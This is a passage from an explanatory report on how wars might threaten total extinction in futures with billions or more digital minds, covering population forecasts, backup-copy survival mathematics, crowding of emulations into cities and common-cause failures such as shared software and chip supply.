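# War and the risk of extinction in futures with very many digital minds

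## Digital minds, war and extinction: what a stranger needs first

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Nobody has shown that one exists. Researchers who study the long-term future still take the possibility seriously, because software is easy to copy, and a civilisation able to make one such mind might have billions of them within years. A war in such a population could kill on an unprecedented scale and still leave most of the population alive. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the number of humans ever born at about 100 billion. A war that killed a tenth of one trillion digital minds would kill that many and leave 900 billion alive. How such wars would affect the chance that everybody dies is a separate question, and it is not obvious whether larger numbers would lower or raise that chance.

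Philosophers dispute whether any computer could be conscious, and some suspect that consciousness needs a biological body. This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that digital minds would be conscious or matter morally for some other reason.

### Copied minds and trained minds

An emulation is a digital mind made by copying the working structure of a particular human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might write convincingly in the diarist's voice. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would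 either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Making an emulation takes three steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain. After death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image them and trace the connections. Then they build a computer model that fits both sets of measurements. This work has hardly begun for humans. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses (the contacts between neurons) measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece.

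Complete maps exist only for much smaller animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents one of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and their partners. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have joined an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The claim should be treated with caution because the underlying brain model takes only the wiring and the number of contacts from the map, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. A separate program predicts which chemical signal each contact uses, and every neuron gets the same firing threshold and timing, because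 nobody can measure these cell by cell. The map also leaves out how contacts change with learning, which a copy of a particular person would almost certainly need. Even the optimistic forecast in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, not the next few years.

Engineers can also build an AI system from scratch, without copying a brain. They set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values and train it on data until it performs well, which might produce a mind, on purpose or as a side effect. This difference could matter for conflict, because an emulation would probably start out with the motives of the brain it came from, as 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* explains, while it is unclear what goals a trained system has, if any. The same profile adds that human motives might not last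 in a strange digital environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with.

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* and found that they thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (median 50%) than a brain simulation (median 15%). The experts were nevertheless more confident that brain simulations could be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems.

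### Why there could be so many

Human populations grow slowly because pregnancy and childhood take time. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that making an exact copy of a digital mind requires only available hardware, and that the copy is mature immediately. Manufacturers could keep building hardware as long as the work of the minds running on it covered its cost. The number of digital minds could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries, until energy, materials or something else ran short. Each mind would also be cheap to maintain, since it would need electricity and a share of a machine but no food or housing.

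Faster hardware also lets the same number of machines run more minds. A processor much faster than a brain can run one mind at many times human speed, or take turns running many minds at ordinary speed.

Holden Karnofsky writes in his Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* that digital people could be backed up like data and could live anywhere computers run, including in space. Shulman and Bostrom note that a new copy can immediately replace a deleted mind. After a war, a population might therefore replace its losses as fast as it could rebuild its computers. But a stored copy is useful only if it survives the war along with someone, or some machine, able to restart it. Shulman and Bostrom also leave open whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, so even the death toll would depend partly on a philosophical choice.

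### Forecasts for this century

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median respondent thought it 73% likely that such a mind would ever exist. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

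Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040. Respondents then estimated how long after its creation all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed, so one digital mind with an unusually rich inner life could count for many humans. The median answers were 1 year for a thousand humans, 2 years for a million, 5 years for a billion and 10 years for a trillion.

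The medians also don't show the long tail of slower forecasts. The mean forecast for reaching the trillion mark was about 498 years, excluding respondents who answered "never". Respondents said that weak demand, regulation, catastrophes, or shortages of computing power, energy or capital could hold back growth. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important, so the medians may overestimate growth.

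In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller, who works at the research group Rethink Priorities, looks for five traits that are easier to observe: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a real or virtual environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system with enough of these traits counts as a digital mind, whether or not it is conscious. Shiller's main method is to estimate the future market for each use of digital minds, from virtual friends to simulated societies, and add up the results.

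| Year | Median | Mean | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The upper estimate is an extreme case because it is based on every use reaching its 97.5th percentile at once. The estimates also count minds as users see them, so a hundred virtual friends, each active for about six hours a week, count as a hundred minds even though they might all run on one cluster of processors. A large number of minds, counted this way, could run in a few buildings.

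The available hardware looks unlikely to support a trillion digital minds by the middle of the century. Shiller uses an estimate of 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second for a human brain, and projects that all the world's AI chips together could perform about 3 × 10^25 per second in 2050 in a moderate scenario and 3 × 10^27 in a highly optimistic one. If every chip ran at full capacity and only ran digital minds, that would support some 30 billion human-sized minds in the moderate scenario and 3 trillion in the optimistic one. Anyone who expects a trillion that soon must be relying on much better software, on AI that speeds up chip-making, or on minds with more than human welfare capacity. Some of the survey's respondents did cite such factors, and Shiller acknowledges that the hardware scenarios leave out any acceleration by AI. Billions by 2050 seems a fair reading of the two sources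 together, though the true number could be much lower or higher.

### What physics would allow

Far larger numbers appear in writing about the distant future, but they are estimates of how many digital minds could exist. Newberry calculates how many a given supply of energy could sustain, and doesn't predict when or whether anyone will build that many. The calculation assumes that digital minds get 1% of the available sunlight and that each uses about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain.

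For the Earth alone, this gives about 140 trillion minds. (The calculation in fact divides by 12 watts. Dividing by 20 watts gives about 85 trillion, which makes no important difference.) With 1% of the Sun's output, the Solar System could support about 10^23 minds, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Multiplying by the number of stars gives about 10^34 for the Milky Way, and multiplying again by the number of galaxies gives 10^44 for the affectable universe, the part that our actions could ever influence. Newberry regards the figures for the galaxy and beyond as conservative, since stars release only a small part of their energy as light and an advanced civilisation might use the rest.

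The Earth figure alone is about 100,000 times Shiller's median for 2050, so an argument that depends on there being 140 trillion minds does not apply to the next few decades. At this scale, the number killed in a war can also be very large while the share killed (deaths divided by the population alive at the time) is very small. In a population of 140 trillion, a war that killed 100 billion minds, as many as all the humans who have ever lived, would kill a share of 0.07%.

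### What a war could end

Total extinction is the death of every mind, biological and digital, with no stored copy that anyone could restart. Human extinction is the death of every biological human, whether or not digital minds survive. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential.

A war could cause human extinction while digital minds survive. For example, one side might release an engineered disease that kills every human, while robots keep the data centres running. Whether most of the future's potential would be lost would depend on what the surviving minds were like and how one values them.

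An existential catastrophe can also happen without any extinction. A war might end with one side in permanent control of everyone else, and digital minds could make that control unusually durable. They need not age or die, and Cold Takes describes how whoever sets up a virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever power changed hands. A war fought with malicious code might instead erase every digital mind and every backup, while billions of humans lived on and later rebuilt what they had lost. That would be the largest massacre in history, but it would not meet any of the definitions above. Only total extinction always includes both human extinction and the loss of the future's potential.

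### Annual and cumulative risk

Annual extinction risk is the probability that total extinction happens in a given calendar year. Call it p. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − p. If p stays the same every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next year's odds, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one extinction in T years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^T

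A risk that is small over a lifetime becomes close to a certainty if it lasts long enough. If p = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the formula gives about 1% over 100 years, about 63% over 10,000 years, and more than 99.99% over 100,000 years.

An annual extinction risk of one in 10,000 is at the low end of the estimates for humans that Newberry collects. Those estimates include human-made dangers and mostly fall between 1% and 20% over the next hundred years, while one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1%. Newberry also cites work that puts the risk from natural causes, such as supervolcanoes and asteroids, probably below one in 87,000 a year. The estimates that include human-made dangers are matters of judgement. All of these figures concern humans, and no comparable record exists for a world with digital minds.

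The formula's result also depends heavily on p never changing. If p starts at 0.0001 and halves every century, the chance of extinction ever happening is only about 2%. For a civilisation that hopes to last millions of years, whether the annual risk rises or falls matters more than its level today. There are three competing views on how that risk changes as digital minds multiply and spread. The first is that huge numbers of minds make extinction by war negligible, because hardly any war could reach all of them. The second is that numbers do not protect minds that a single event or a shared flaw could destroy together. The third is that more settlements and more actors raise the risk, because each adds another party that could start a war or build a weapon able to end everything.

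## The case that a huge population makes extinction by war negligible

Vasco Grilo used records of past wars to estimate how likely a war is to cause human extinction. Grilo defended the estimate in an online exchange with Stephen Clare, who had published a much higher one. In that exchange, Grilo remarked that wars in the far future might routinely destroy trillions of digital minds without any meaningful risk of destroying all of them, because the population would be so large. Grilo hoped such wars would not happen and called them only a possibility.

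The remark arose from a disagreement about how to measure wars. Clare preferred to count the deaths in each war, as scholars of international relations usually do. Grilo counted the deaths in each year as a share of everyone alive, since extinction requires that share to reach 100%. A war's total deaths can be a misleading guide to extinction risk because births continue during the war. A war that killed 8 billion people over a hundred years would kill about as many people as are alive today, but humanity might never come close to extinction. By Grilo's figures, combatant deaths in the First World War equalled about 0.5% of the world's population, which still grew by about 2% between 1914 and 1918. In the Second World War, combatant deaths equalled 0.8% of the population, which grew by nearly 5%.

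Digital minds would strengthen both parts of this argument. Suppose that 10^15 of them exist, about seven times Newberry's figure for the Earth. A war that killed a trillion would kill 0.1% of them, and the survivors could restore the population if one in every 999 copied itself once. A war that killed 99.9% would still leave a trillion minds, which would need to double only ten times to reach the old total. Even a single survivor would need only about fifty doublings, given enough hardware. Copying would restore the population's size, but not any particular mind that had died without a backup.

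Small biological populations don't recover so easily. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) lists several of their problems, including inbreeding, predators and the difficulty of finding mates. These can create a critical size below which a population tends to shrink until it disappears. Digital minds don't need mates, so they might avoid this problem. But a digital population could have its own critical size, because somebody or something has to run the power stations and make the chips.

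### The share killed must fall as the population grows

A large population lowers the risk of extinction only if wars tend to kill a smaller share of it than they would of a small population. If the odds of losing any given share were the same for populations of every size, a population of 10^15 would be as likely to lose all its members as a population of a thousand, though each war would kill more minds.

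Whether a larger population loses a smaller share of its members depends on how the deaths are related. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) distinguishes population changes caused by events that affect individuals independently from those caused by events that affect the whole population. The first usually grow with the square root of the population size, and the second in proportion to it.

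For example, suppose that a war gives each of 10^15 minds a separate 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 100 trillion, and the actual number would typically differ from that by only about 10 million. The share killed would therefore be almost exactly 10%, and the chance of everyone dying would be negligible. Now suppose instead that the war has a 10% chance of releasing a weapon that kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is still 100 trillion, but the chance of extinction is 10%, however many minds there are.

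Population biologists have found the same divide in models of how long a species lasts. In the models that Ovaskainen and Meerson review, if conditions are stable and the only danger is chance in individual births and deaths, the average time to extinction grows roughly as e^(bK), where K is the number of individuals the environment can support and b is a positive constant. Multiplying K by ten then raises the average survival time to about its tenth power. Strong shocks that affect everyone can reduce this to a power of K, which grows far more slowly. If bad conditions last long enough, the risk stops depending on K. Grilo's remark is therefore best supported when conditions are stable.

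Human history offers some evidence that war kills a smaller share of larger populations. Oka, Kissel and colleagues argue in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* that larger groups send a smaller proportion of their members to war and lose a smaller proportion in it, whatever their form of social organisation. Their data cover 295 societies and 430 conflicts going back to 2500 BC, according to *War, what is it good for?*, a summary by a member of the team. *Violence, city size and geographical isolation in African cities* reports a similar pattern, with casualties rising roughly with the 0.49th power of a city's population. A city with ten times as many people would have about three times as many casualties, so its rate per resident would be about 70% lower.

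It is less clear that population size causes the fall in the share killed. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected a similar study of war deaths as "mindless curve-fitting" in Scientific American's article *Steven Pinker*. His example was the difference between Soviet and Indian losses in the Second World War, which surely had more to do with Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union than with the size of either population. If that is right, extra digital minds would lower the share killed only if they lived away from the fighting. The data also describe ordinary conflicts among, at most, billions of people. Extinction risk depends on whether a rare war could kill everyone, and a low death rate in most wars does not rule that out.

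### How backup copies could last forever

The strongest formal support for the argument comes from *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, a short report by Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) on how anything that faces a constant risk of destruction could survive indefinitely. They don't discuss war, and a copy in their model could be a person, a file or anything else of value. One can apply the model to total extinction by treating each copy as a settlement of digital minds that could restart the others.

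Let m be the probability that a given copy disappears during one period, which might be a year or a century. Assume that the copies' fates are independent, and that the survivors replace any losses before the next period starts. With N copies, the probability that all of them disappear in the same period is

m^N

If m is 0.1, a single copy has a one in ten chance of disappearing in each period. Ten copies have a one in 10 billion chance of all disappearing in the same period, and each further copy divides that risk by ten.

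If N stays constant, this risk is the same in every period, so extinction is eventually certain. For example, ten copies with m = 0.1 have a 37% chance of lasting 10 billion periods.

The number of copies must therefore keep growing. Write N(t) for the number in period t. The chance of surviving forever is the chance of surviving the first period, times the chance of surviving the second, and so on without end:

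P = (1 − m^N(1)) × (1 − m^N(2)) × (1 − m^N(3)) × …

Although every factor is less than 1, the product stays above zero if the risks fall fast enough that their sum, m^N(1) + m^N(2) + m^N(3) + …, is finite. In that case, the risks remaining after some period add up to less than one half, so the chance of a disaster after that period is also less than one half. Only a finite number of periods come before then, and these cannot reduce the overall chance of survival to zero. If the sum is infinite, P is zero.

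Adding one copy per period is enough. N(t) then equals t, and the risks are m, m², m³ and so on, which add up to m/(1 − m). Eubanks (2008) had already shown this in *Survival Strategies* with the example of someone who buys one more hard drive every year and replaces any that fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong's main result is that much slower growth will do. Let the number of copies be log_a(t), the power to which a number a must be raised to give t. The risk in period t is then

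m^(log_a t) = t^(−s), where s = ln(1/m) / ln(a)

The sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … is finite whenever s is greater than 1, which happens when a is less than 1/m. A larger a means slower growth, and if a is 1/m or more, the copies multiply too slowly and extinction is certain in the end. (The formula gives zero copies in period 1, so in practice one has to add a starting copy. This makes no difference to whether the sum is finite.)

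The table below gives results for m = 0.1, ignoring the need to round to whole copies.

| Copies in period t | Copies in the millionth period | Chance of surviving a million periods | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, fixed | 10 | 99.99% | 0 |
| 1 + log₁₀(t) | 7 | 24% | 0 |
| 1 + 2 log₁₀(t) | 13 | 84% | 84% |
| t | 1 million | 89% | 89% |

A schedule that reaches only thirteen copies by the millionth period is almost as safe as one that reaches a million. Both carry most of their risk in the first few periods, when they have only one or two copies, so a constant ten copies is safer than either over the first million periods. Starting with ten copies and adding two more each time the elapsed time grows tenfold would reduce this early risk and keep the total risk over all of time below two in 10 billion.

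The result also covers risks that change over time. Sandberg and Armstrong consider an m that falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where a larger α means a faster fall. If α is greater than 1, even a single copy has some chance of lasting forever. If α is 1, two copies are enough. For values between 0 and 1, they state that the number of copies must still grow logarithmically, though this looks too strict if survivors keep replacing losses at the same pace. With α = 1/2, the combined risk to three copies falls in proportion to 1/t^1.5, which has a finite sum over time. A civilisation whose settlements slowly became safer would then need only a fixed number of them to have some chance of lasting forever.

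The model leaves out physics, so "forever" is a mathematical ideal. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the number of copies can grow at most with the cube of time, because nothing can spread faster than light and each copy needs some matter and energy. Cubic growth is much faster than logarithmic growth, so this limit would not be a problem for a very long time. Eventually, though, the expansion of the universe would put new material out of reach, and matter might become too unstable to store anything.

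### How fast the survivors must copy themselves

The model works only if survivors can replace the losses, and the report contains what appears to be a slip on this point. Sandberg and Armstrong write that the required rate of copying falls over time towards 1/m. But if a fraction m disappears in each period, a fraction 1 − m remains, and the survivors have to multiply by

1/(1 − m)

to restore the original number. The printed formula would be right if m stood for the fraction that survives.

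If m is 0.1, ten of 100 copies disappear and 90 remain. The population must grow by a factor of 1.11 to recover, which takes one new copy for every nine survivors. The printed limit gives a factor of ten, which is too high. When losses are heavy, the printed limit is too low. If m is 0.9, only ten of 100 copies remain and they must multiply tenfold, but the printed limit gives 1.11.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction, because the required rate is still bounded for any m below 1. But the corrected figure gives a better idea of what recovery from war would take. If a war destroyed 99% of settlements, the remaining ones would have to multiply a hundredfold before the next war to restore their original number. If wars came too often for that, N would shrink from one war to the next and the risk of extinction would rise.

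### Copies that share a fate

All of these results depend on independence. Sandberg and Armstrong relax it with a simple example in which a fraction r of the M copies share one fate, so that they all survive or all disappear together, while the rest remain independent. The group that shares a fate then counts as a single copy. Adding the (1 − r)M independent ones gives a risk of

m^(1 + (1 − r)M)

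If m = 0.1, M = 100 and r = 0.9, ninety copies act as one and ten are independent, which is equivalent to having eleven independent copies. The risk is then 10^−11 per period, which is tiny but still enormously higher than the 10^−100 if all hundred were independent. Getting back to 10^−100 would take 990 copies in total. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that logarithmic growth in the number of copies still suffices as long as r stays the same.

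The risk rises steeply as r approaches 1. If 99 of the 100 copies share a fate, there are effectively only two copies and the risk is one in a hundred. If all 100 share a fate, the risk is one in ten, the same as for a single copy.

Sandberg and Armstrong also allow for risks that depend on how many copies exist, such as the risk that a large collection of backups attracts terrorists. They ask how many copies would be needed to be as safe as N independent ones. If the answer is N², the thirteen copies in the table become 169, which a civilisation with 10^15 minds could easily maintain. If the number needed grows exponentially with N, the total must grow roughly in proportion to time or to a power of it, which is still possible. But this reasoning holds only if adding enough copies can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero.

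A danger that threatens every copy at once breaks that condition. If c is the probability per period of an event that destroys everything, the total risk is

c + (1 − c)m^N

With c at one in a million and m = 0.1, six copies give a risk of about two in a million. A hundred copies give about one in a million, and adding more could not lower the risk further. At that rate, the chance of extinction over a million periods would be about 63%. Eubanks makes the same point about the hard drives, whose chance of lasting forever drops to zero if there is any constant yearly chance of losing them all together.

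Sandberg and Armstrong concede that common-cause losses would probably dominate in practice. Some could come from the backup system itself, which might fail to notice that a copy had disappeared or replace it with a faulty one. They suggest running several independent backup systems, with a further system to repair those, and so on in a slowly growing tree. This would help against internal faults, but outside dangers and flaws in the tree's design would remain. They write that past some point, the risk of losing every copy through separate accidents would be so small that more copies would bring no further advantage.

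Uncertainty about the model has a similar effect. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident that a hundred settlements are independent, and thinks that otherwise they all share one fate, with m = 0.1. The overall risk is then about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 per period. The independent case adds only about 10^−100. No one could reasonably believe the risk is anywhere near 10^−100 without extraordinary evidence of independence or a direct way to reduce the shared danger.

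### The number of minds and the number of sites

N in these formulas is the number of independent copies or sites, not the number of minds. Setting N to 10^15 would give a risk of 0.1 to the power of 10^15, but this would be valid only if each mind had its own hardware, power supply and defences, and no event could harm more than one of them.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg recalled a calculation that all of humanity could live in uploaded form on computers powered by solar panels covering part of the Sahara. Billions of minds would then live in one place, and a bomb or power failure that destroyed the whole installation would kill all of them, so N would be 1. (Sandberg doubted that such a future would last, since somebody would eventually want to explore space.) In this model, only a thousand minds spread over twenty truly independent sites would be far safer.

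Grilo's remark therefore depends on a huge population occupying many independent sites. This is plausible, because a population of 10^15 would need a great deal of energy and material, which would probably force it to build in many places. In the same interview, Sandberg suggested that civilisations mostly collapse through bad luck, since their risk of collapse doesn't seem to rise with age, and that the best protection is to have several of them. If one collapsed, the others could resettle its part of space. Distance might also make it harder for one attack to reach every site. But a large population could just as well concentrate in a few places where energy was cheap, or depend on a single network, and we couldn't tell from its size alone whether it had many independent sites.

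A better reason to expect safety in numbers is that larger populations have more wealth. Preventing total extinction requires backing up only enough minds and equipment to start again. Twenty remote shelters holding a million minds each would protect 20 million, or one in every 50 million members of a population of 10^15. If a war destroyed everything except one shelter, the minds in it could grow back to 10^15 after about thirty doublings. A population of 100 million would have to put a fifth of its members into shelters to fill the same twenty. Larger populations can thus get the same protection with a much smaller share of their resources, although nothing guarantees that they will.

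### Keeping stored minds intact

A stored mind has to last until somebody needs it, perhaps for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values or goals far into the future, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Part of their argument is that error correction can keep digital information intact and distant backups can protect it from local disasters. The same methods would work for a stored mind, which is also digital information.

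Error correction deals with small faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a single bit (a 0 or 1) in a computer's memory. If each bit has a 1.5 × 10^−11 chance of flipping on any given day, an unprotected bit has only about a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without a flip. A computer can protect its data by storing five copies of every bit and, once a day, resetting all five to the majority value. An error then becomes permanent only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day, so a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without a permanent error. Three copies of each bit would not be enough, because a petabyte contains so many bits that a million or more errors would probably remain.

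Majority voting doesn't help if a fire destroys the whole machine, so complete copies are also needed elsewhere. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each day, and the survivors replace any lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is then 0.001^5, or 10^−15, and the chance that at least one copy survives for a billion years is about 99.96%. This is Sandberg and Armstrong's m^N with m = 0.001 and N = 5. The two methods together require 25 times as much storage as the original data.

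Backing up every mind could be a heavy burden for a society in which rival groups compete for resources, because a group that skimped on backups could run more minds on the same hardware or build more weapons. Protecting a small number of minds well enough to prevent extinction would take very few resources, so competition seems more likely to leave ordinary individuals without backups than to leave a whole civilisation without any.

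Real storage systems may also do worse than such calculations suggest. Rosenthal (2010) questions the common belief that data are safe with a few backups and checksums, which are short codes calculated from the data and used to detect changes. The estimates above are based on known daily failure rates and independent failures. Small departures from these assumptions matter a great deal over a billion years. For instance, a disaster that destroyed all five copies at once, and struck once every billion years on average, would cut their chance of lasting that long from 99.96% to about 37%.

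The backups also need working machines, electricity and someone to make repairs throughout this time, and a war could destroy all of these while leaving the stored data intact.

Finnveden and colleagues expect institutions to be very stable against ordinary accidents, but they make an exception for worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action by intelligent beings. For war, this exception is the most important limit on their argument. An enemy who knew where the five backups were could attack them all on the same day, and 0.001^5 would then no longer be a good estimate of the probability of losing them.

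## The case that numbers do not protect minds that can be lost together

An attack on every backup at once is a common-cause loss, in which one event or shared flaw destroys many sites or copies. If such losses are the main danger, a population's chance of surviving a war depends on how many independent sites it has, not on how many minds they hold. A trillion minds might all live in one city, or be spread over thousands of sites that all depend on the same software or chip supplier.

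### Why emulations might crowd into a few cities

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) about an economy run by brain emulations ("ems"). He expects most of them to live close together because large cities make people more productive, as he explains in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015). When a city's population doubles, output per person tends to rise by about 10% and patents per person by 21%, while each resident needs about a tenth less road and electric cable. But crime per person also rises by 12%, and the cost of traffic congestion by 34%. Hanson thinks congestion is now what limits the size of cities.

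Ems would avoid most of the drawbacks of large cities. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson describes city centres full of office workers with virtual bodies, whose brains stay put during meetings and exchange signals. He also expects well-designed computers to be very secure against theft, assault and disease. Without the main drawbacks of size, most ems might live in a handful of huge cities, or even just one.

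Minds able to meet over a cable would still need to live near each other, because fast minds notice short delays. Hanson told io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that a typical em office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a question and its answer take at least a thousandth of a second between two ems 100 kilometres apart, which would feel to them like a full second. If they were 10,000 kilometres apart, each reply would seem to take 100 seconds, which would ruin most conversations.

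Hanson also appeals to history. In the farming era, towns of any given size held about 25% fewer people in total than towns half as big, so most people lived in the smallest ones. In rich countries today, people are spread about equally over all the feasible sizes. A further shift that way would put most of the population in the largest cities. He adds that the typical community has roughly squared in size from one era to the next, from bands of a few dozen foragers to villages of about a thousand farmers to cities of about a million. Squaring once more gives a trillion. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the argument from congestion is much better.

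Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that if all ems lived in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could kill them all. He allowed that ems might deal with other threats, such as global warming and nuclear weapons, better than humans would, and found it unclear which effect would be larger.

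The crowding may not go so far. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, complains that Hanson's book supports its claim about cities with a press article on the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum says that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but that this doesn't follow from the article. Amazon is also partly a counterexample, since it divides its data centres among separate regions so that a local disaster cannot stop them all.

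Heat is another obstacle to housing so many minds in one city. A trillion minds using 20 watts each, Newberry's figure for a human brain, would need 20 terawatts, about as much power as humanity now gets from all sources. If they ran a thousand times faster and their energy use rose in proportion, they would need about a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hanson expects cooling to be a serious problem and pictures tall, hot cities with about half their volume filled with pipes for cooling fluid. But no pipes could carry the heat of a trillion such fast minds out of a single city, so the minds would have to spread out unless their hardware was far more efficient than a brain.

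Even in Hanson's scenario, some minds would live outside the cities. He expects ems with physical bodies to work away from the city centres in mining, farming, manufacturing and transport, and biological humans mostly to retire and live comfortably on their investments. Bombing the cities would then kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. But Baum thinks such clever ems would find a way to take the humans' wealth, and that humans would probably die out or barely get by. If he is right, fewer people would be left outside the cities when a war came.

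### Shared software

Minds that run on the same software can die together even if they are on opposite sides of the planet. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They frame the issue in terms of property rights in CPU cycles, the tiny steps in which a processor works. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computers can in practice control who uses these cycles, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if the cycles are easy to steal.

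Theft would matter so much because an em needs processor time as a human needs food. A state that broke into its rival's computers could stop the minds there and run copies of its own soldiers or engineers on the same machines. Those copies could then help it break into more. A small lead in hacking might grow into complete victory within days, and a state that feared this would have a reason to attack first. The attacker could also keep the minds it captured. Hanson points out that thieves could torture a stolen copy of an em for its secrets or force it to compete with the original.

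Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, publishing the technology would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness might be more dangerous. They find some arguments that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open research and open-source code. They also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would be slower and the effects more gradual. A gradual start would leave more time to build separate sites before anyone could attack them all.

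Stealing machines would not by itself kill everyone, since a thief wants them to run minds on. For total extinction, somebody would have to release code that erased minds and their backups, and the code would have to spread to the attacker's own side. Biological humans would also have to die, either in some other way or because they depended on the erased systems for food and power.

An accident in 2024 gives some idea of how software failures spread. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its program on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines, hospitals and banks around the world had already lost use of their systems. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

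These computers failed within an hour and a half of each other because they all relied on the same supplier. They were on different continents and belonged to thousands of organisations, most of them unconnected, so a map of their locations would have made them look independent.

The outage is much weaker evidence that one flaw could destroy every mind. More than 99% of Windows computers kept working, as did computers with other operating systems, and the crashed machines mostly kept their data. But the outage was an accident, and an enemy would try to reach more systems and erase their data. Recovery also relied on human technicians, whom the crash did not disable. If the technicians had been digital minds running on the crashed machines, someone else would have had to restart them.

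Copying could also make the minds themselves alike. Hanson suggests training one em as a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. The copies would all start with the original's weaknesses, so a trick that persuaded one to open a file or reveal a password would probably work on most of the others. Their experiences would gradually make them different, but many of Hanson's ems would not exist long enough for that, because he expects most workers to be copies that last about eight hours.

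### Power, chips and repairs

A digital mind stops if its power fails, even if its hardware is intact. It need not die, because someone can restart it later if its data survive. But a war could shut down a whole population without hitting any of the buildings that house it. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, for example, produces an electromagnetic pulse that could disable power grids over much of a continent. In a city as hot as the ones Hanson describes, losing the cooling pumps might be almost as bad as losing power, since the computers would have to shut down or overheat.

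Digital minds would also need new chips as their machines wore out. Nearly all of today's most advanced chips depend on printing equipment from one Dutch company, ASML. If digital minds relied on a supply chain this narrow, a war could cut off new chips to every site by destroying a few factories.

A very large population would not last much longer than a smaller one. Suppose that a war destroys all the chip factories but leaves 10^15 computers, each running one mind. Suppose also that a computer lasts five years on average and that a working computer is equally likely to fail in any year. The number still working would halve about every three and a half years, and the last would fail after about 176 years. If the war left only a million computers, a billionth as many, the last would fail after about 72 years.

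Even 72 years is a long time to rebuild a factory, particularly for minds that think a thousand times faster than we do. The survivors could also switch off most of their computers and save them as spares, so running out of chips would be unlikely to cause extinction by itself. It would be much more dangerous if the war had also destroyed the robots and people able to do physical work, because the remaining minds could design a new factory but not build one.

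Mines and power stations raise the same problem. If site A gets its spare parts from site B, destroying B makes the eventual loss of A more likely, so the two are not independent. An independent site would have to keep running after every other site was lost. Few sites would probably meet this standard without deliberate effort, because Hanson's figures indicate that industries are more productive when they concentrate, so buying chips from a distant city would usually be cheaper than making them locally.

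### The chance that one war kills everyone

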